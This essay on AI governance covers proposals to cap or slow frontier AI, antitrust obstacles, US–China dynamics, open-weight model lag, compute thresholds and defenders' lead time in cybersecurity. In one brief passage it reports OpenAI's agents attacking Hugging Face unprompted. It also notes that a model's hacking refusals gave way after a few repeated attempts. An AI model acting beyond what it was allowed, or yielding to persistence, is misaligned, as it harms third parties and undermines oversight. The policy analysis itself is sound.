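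Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in principle on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, beginning with the ability to monitor their models.

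Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They have not said where the first limit lies, so nobody can tell when OpenAI would have to stop. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei's second essay, from the same day, relies more on law, including official power to block training.

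After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help contain an accident that crosses borders. It does not slow training, but officials would need this kind of contact before they could negotiate a limit.

The parts of these proposals that would slow companies down are vague about the penalty for violations. Companies could partly make up for this by agreeing that if one breaks the limit, the others no longer have to follow it. This deters violations only if they are discovered quickly. A company caught by an evaluator after two weeks has gained two weeks of progress, but one that goes undetected for six months may have gained more than the usual lead between American companies.

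### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements among competitors to restrict output. A promise among rivals to postpone their next models closely resembles such an agreement.

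Good intentions may not be a defence. A society of engineers that banned its members from competing on price argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because Congress had chosen competition and judges could not decide that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous.

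Agreements among competitors to slow development warrant suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An agreement to slow AI development could likewise delay safety improvements if it covered research on safeguards as well as on capabilities.

Agreements on common tests or shared information about hazards are easier to defend, because courts usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. Each company could also announce its own limit without coordinating with its rivals. Companies considering a joint limit on progress could ask the Justice Department for its view beforehand, but a favourable answer would not bind the courts. Presidential encouragement does not exempt them from the act either, so the White House accord offers little protection.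 Congress could pass an exemption or impose the limit itself. A voluntary pact would lose much of its advantage in speed if it needed an act of Congress, although a narrow exemption might pass sooner than a full system of regulation.

### Would slowing down help China?

Amodei wants to slow AI development without letting China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of another developer's model.

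The size of the lead limits how much time this strategy can gain. If American developers are nine months ahead and stop, Chinese developers catch up in nine months. If the Americans continue at half speed, their lead lasts 18 months, but they make only nine months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, by the time the Chinese catch up, the Americans have delayed the most advanced models by nine months. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", which is longer than most of the range he estimated for the lead. To gain that much time, he would need China to slow down too, either by choice or because of export controls.

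This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace if the Americans slowed down. They might slow down too, because they learn partly from American research and models. Export controls could also lengthen the lead, but only if they work. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

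The same controls make an international agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In the race model's terms, both governments expressed high enmity. But a disaster would harm both countries, so they have a reason to agree on narrow limits even if neither trusts the other. They would probably find it easier to start with the hazards both fear most, such as models that break into other computers, than with a general limit on progress.

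Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and people would lose great benefits. His objection about authoritarian states applies to a ban by the United States alone, but it has less force against a ban that China also accepted and both countries could verify.

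### Who gains from a slower race?

Critics also suspect that Anthropic is calling for restraint because the company would benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower development, and he does not trust the industry to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that large companies could afford the new obligations, while smaller competitors could not.

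The magazine also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason not to let a company choose who checks its compliance with an agreement among rivals, although they do not make the evaluators' findings wrong, and METR has criticised Anthropic several times.

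Amodei's motives matter less than the kind of rule the companies adopt. Fixed costs, such as audits and lawyers, favour big companies, but a cap on capability first restrains whichever company is closest to it. If companies agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.75, for example, an OpenAI model at 0.76 could barely improve, while Microsoft could improve considerably on its 0.819. The leader would lose much of its advantage. That may make it reluctant to sign, but it is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the agreement is a cartel for the leader's benefit.

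A rule that slowed every company's progress by the same proportion would largely preserve the companies' current ranking. This would suit the leader better, so companies further behind would have more reason to refuse. They might accept if the rule exempted models that were both well below the frontier and below the level at which the danger begins.

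## Harms and developers that early governance does not reach

Even if every leading company signed an agreement to slow down, obeyed the law and tested its models honestly, people could still do harm with those models after release, and developers outside the agreement could build and publish their own.

### Harms that appear only in use

Some faults are too rare for testers to find. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice once in 10 million conversations. A developer that tests it in 100,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day.

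*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives other reasons why dangers may emerge late. A model may interact badly with systems that were not part of the test, or criminals may think of uses that the testers did not. Some effects also take a long time to appear, as when job losses leave a critical industry more vulnerable. No test of a checkpoint could reveal that harm, because it depends on the decisions of many employers.

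A released model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, when users connect it to new tools, find better ways to prompt it, or let it work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking task, in hours of human expert work, that models complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A developer that tested only the smaller budget would have badly underestimated what a customer could do with the larger one.

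### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers and governments mostly look for safety in the model, although harm often depends on information the model does not have. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, reads like any other email. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to. To prevent this misuse, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

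They would therefore put most defences where the attacks arrive, such as email filters, lists of malicious websites, and software that detects fake accounts on social media. Testers would stop asking whether someone could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes, and would instead warn society about what attackers will soon be able to do. This is an argument for resilience, the ability to withstand an attack whichever model the attacker uses. Some of these defences are worth having anyway, and one reader of the essay pointed out that better ventilation in buildings would protect people from existing viruses as well as engineered ones.

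Resilience helps even when developers follow no rules. But it is expensive, and as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, much of the cost falls on people who did not build the models or profit from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. It therefore doesn't remove the need to act before release. A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they are useful, a flawed model can affect its successor while only staff use it, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer asking them to. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the test environment failed in that attack as well as the model, but that is a reason to govern the environment before the model has users.

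*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, takes the more sensible view that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. For example, they want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children because such images are harmful whatever the user intends.

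In 2024 they thought that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least in finding software flaws automatically, but that judgement now looks out of date. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in one of ten attempts the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, weakly defended companies, of which there are a great many, and only once an attacker has some access.

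### Correcting a model after release

A developer that keeps control of its model can still limit the damage. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features or filtering answers, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts its customers can send each hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and an opposition group uses them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit, except for pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the attackers and tightening its controls.

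To act this quickly, a company has to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction, who can order it, and what customers would use instead. Otherwise it faces the entrenchment Collingridge described. A company that restricts its model may also lose customers to a rival that does not.

The company also has to notice the misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be easier than preventing it, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has already happened. That works for a long propaganda campaign but is much less useful if one answer is enough to do the harm, because the company cannot take the answer back.

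Most corrections stop working once a model's weights are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer monitor every user, ban the dangerous ones or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can often remove the model's refusals too. AISI did not need to do that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

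A developer can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. But a determined user can supply some of the missing material in a document or through further training.

Publishing weights also has benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending its data to another company, and researchers can study the model closely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. A ban on open weights would therefore take a tool from some victims as well as from attackers.

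### How far behind the other developers are

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, most of which publish the weights of their best models. An American or European regulator cannot inspect a training run in Beijing. The United States does not always cover open models at home either. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly omits them.

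These developers become a concern once they reach the level at which frontier companies decided that a model needed strong safeguards, even if they are still behind the frontier. Researchers usually estimate how soon that might happen by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for the leading open models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several earlier estimates, and CAISI and AISI ran tests of their own.

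| Date | Source | What was compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models in general | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, across five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The best open models since January, on a general index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
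| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, on a general index | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, on the same index | 177 days |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation, which included some unpublished tests. *How far behind are open models?* also estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that poor hosting services can make open models look worse than they are.

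Measuring a lag in months can also hide a big difference in ability. Kimi K3 came out about three months after two closed models that, in UK AISI's view, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. When AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

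All these figures measure how far open models lag behind models that companies have released or announced. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic held back Mythos for months, so open models are probably further behind the best internal models than the table suggests.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so its later result suggests that open models were catching up. In November 2026, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months because of tighter rules on renting advanced chips abroad and better protection against distillation. The forecast is based on press reports, and a few weeks later the leading Chinese model was only about three months behind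 on Raschka's measure.

### Why a fixed compute threshold wears away

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones. A developer that needs less computing power to reach a given ability can also stay below a legal threshold based on computing power.

Take the invented Californian model, which needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could train an equally capable model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations a year later, and with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years. The time it takes for a model that needs *C* operations to fall below a threshold *T* is

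ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*g*) years

where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. With threefold gains, an equally capable model drops below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ after only two months.

Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 to about 60 times.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall below 10²⁶ | Time to fall below the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
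| 3 times | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2 months | 27 months |
| 10 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 weeks | 13 months |
| 60 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 16 days | 7 months |

The times in the fourth column are short mainly because the hypothetical model was barely above the threshold. A model that needed 10²⁷ operations would take about 25 months to fall below 10²⁶ with threefold annual gains, and just under seven months with sixtyfold annual gains.

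People disagree about the rate partly because they count different things. Low estimates may include only better ways to train a model from scratch, while high ones may include everything that helps a later developer match an older model, such as better data and distillation. Distillation saves the later developer a lot of computing power, but only because someone else has already trained the stronger model. High estimates are still relevant to a law that counts only the later developer's own training. But extending them far into the future would be unwise, since a 60-fold gain each year would mean a 3,600-fold improvement in two years.

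A fixed threshold will probably continue to cover the newest frontier models, because their developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones. It will miss developers who later use those gains to match older frontier models at lower cost. How much this matters depends on the type of harm. An older model that can find software flaws is less useful to a criminal if defenders have already fixed those flaws, but one that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous unless defences against the weapon have improved.

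Legislators could lower the threshold each year, but if they divided it by three annually, it would be about 4 × 10²³ operations after five years, only slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover many small companies and perhaps some universities. A threshold based on a model's measured abilities would avoid this, but officials would have to know that a model existed before they could test it.

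Inspecting large data centres would also miss people who download capable models and run them at home. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

If other developers will eventually build or obtain the same abilities, the frontier companies' lead gives defenders time to prepare. Mozilla has used some of that time to make Firefox safer. Its engineers first worked with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in one release. They then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which they fixed in a later release, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in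 the previous 14 months combined.

This head start lasted at least six months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model still scored slightly below Mythos Preview in hacking in October, although they warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, does more good when defenders can use it in the meantime.

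But defenders have to deliver their fixes as well as write them, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw before users receive it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks. It did so for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

A defender's lead gives less protection when users are slow to install fixes. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders with a frontier model fix 30 per cent of the remaining flaws in a system each month, and that attackers get an equally good model after *L* months. The share of flaws left at that point is 0.7^*L* if users install fixes immediately, but 0.7^(*L* − 3) if they take three months to install each fix.

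| Lead | Flaws left if users install fixes immediately | Flaws left if they take three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24% | 70% |
| 7 months | 8% | 24% |
| 9 months | 4% | 12% |

Installing fixes three months sooner helps a user as much as lengthening the lead by three months, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

Even the better figures are not very reassuring, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a system started with ten flaws and 8 per cent of such flaws remain on average, there is still a 58 per cent chance that at least one is left. Defenders should therefore also use the lead to limit what an intruder can do, for example by separating networks and keeping offline backups.

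Many organisations will not manage this in a few months. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that open tools that stop one attack can help stop millions more. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this claim overstated, and The Next Web reports his argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

Open-weight developers can also give defenders some time. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the rate in the example, defenders could fix about 16 per cent of the flaws in two weeks, but a hospital that takes three months to install fixes would not yet have any of them.

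*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. It would help to ask how long defenders need to prepare for a particular danger. Six months is a long time for a browser company that can update its software over the internet, but very little time to improve the ventilation of a country's buildings or expand its vaccine factories. For biological weapons, then, a lead of a few months is a poor substitute for keeping the dangerous ability out of published models.
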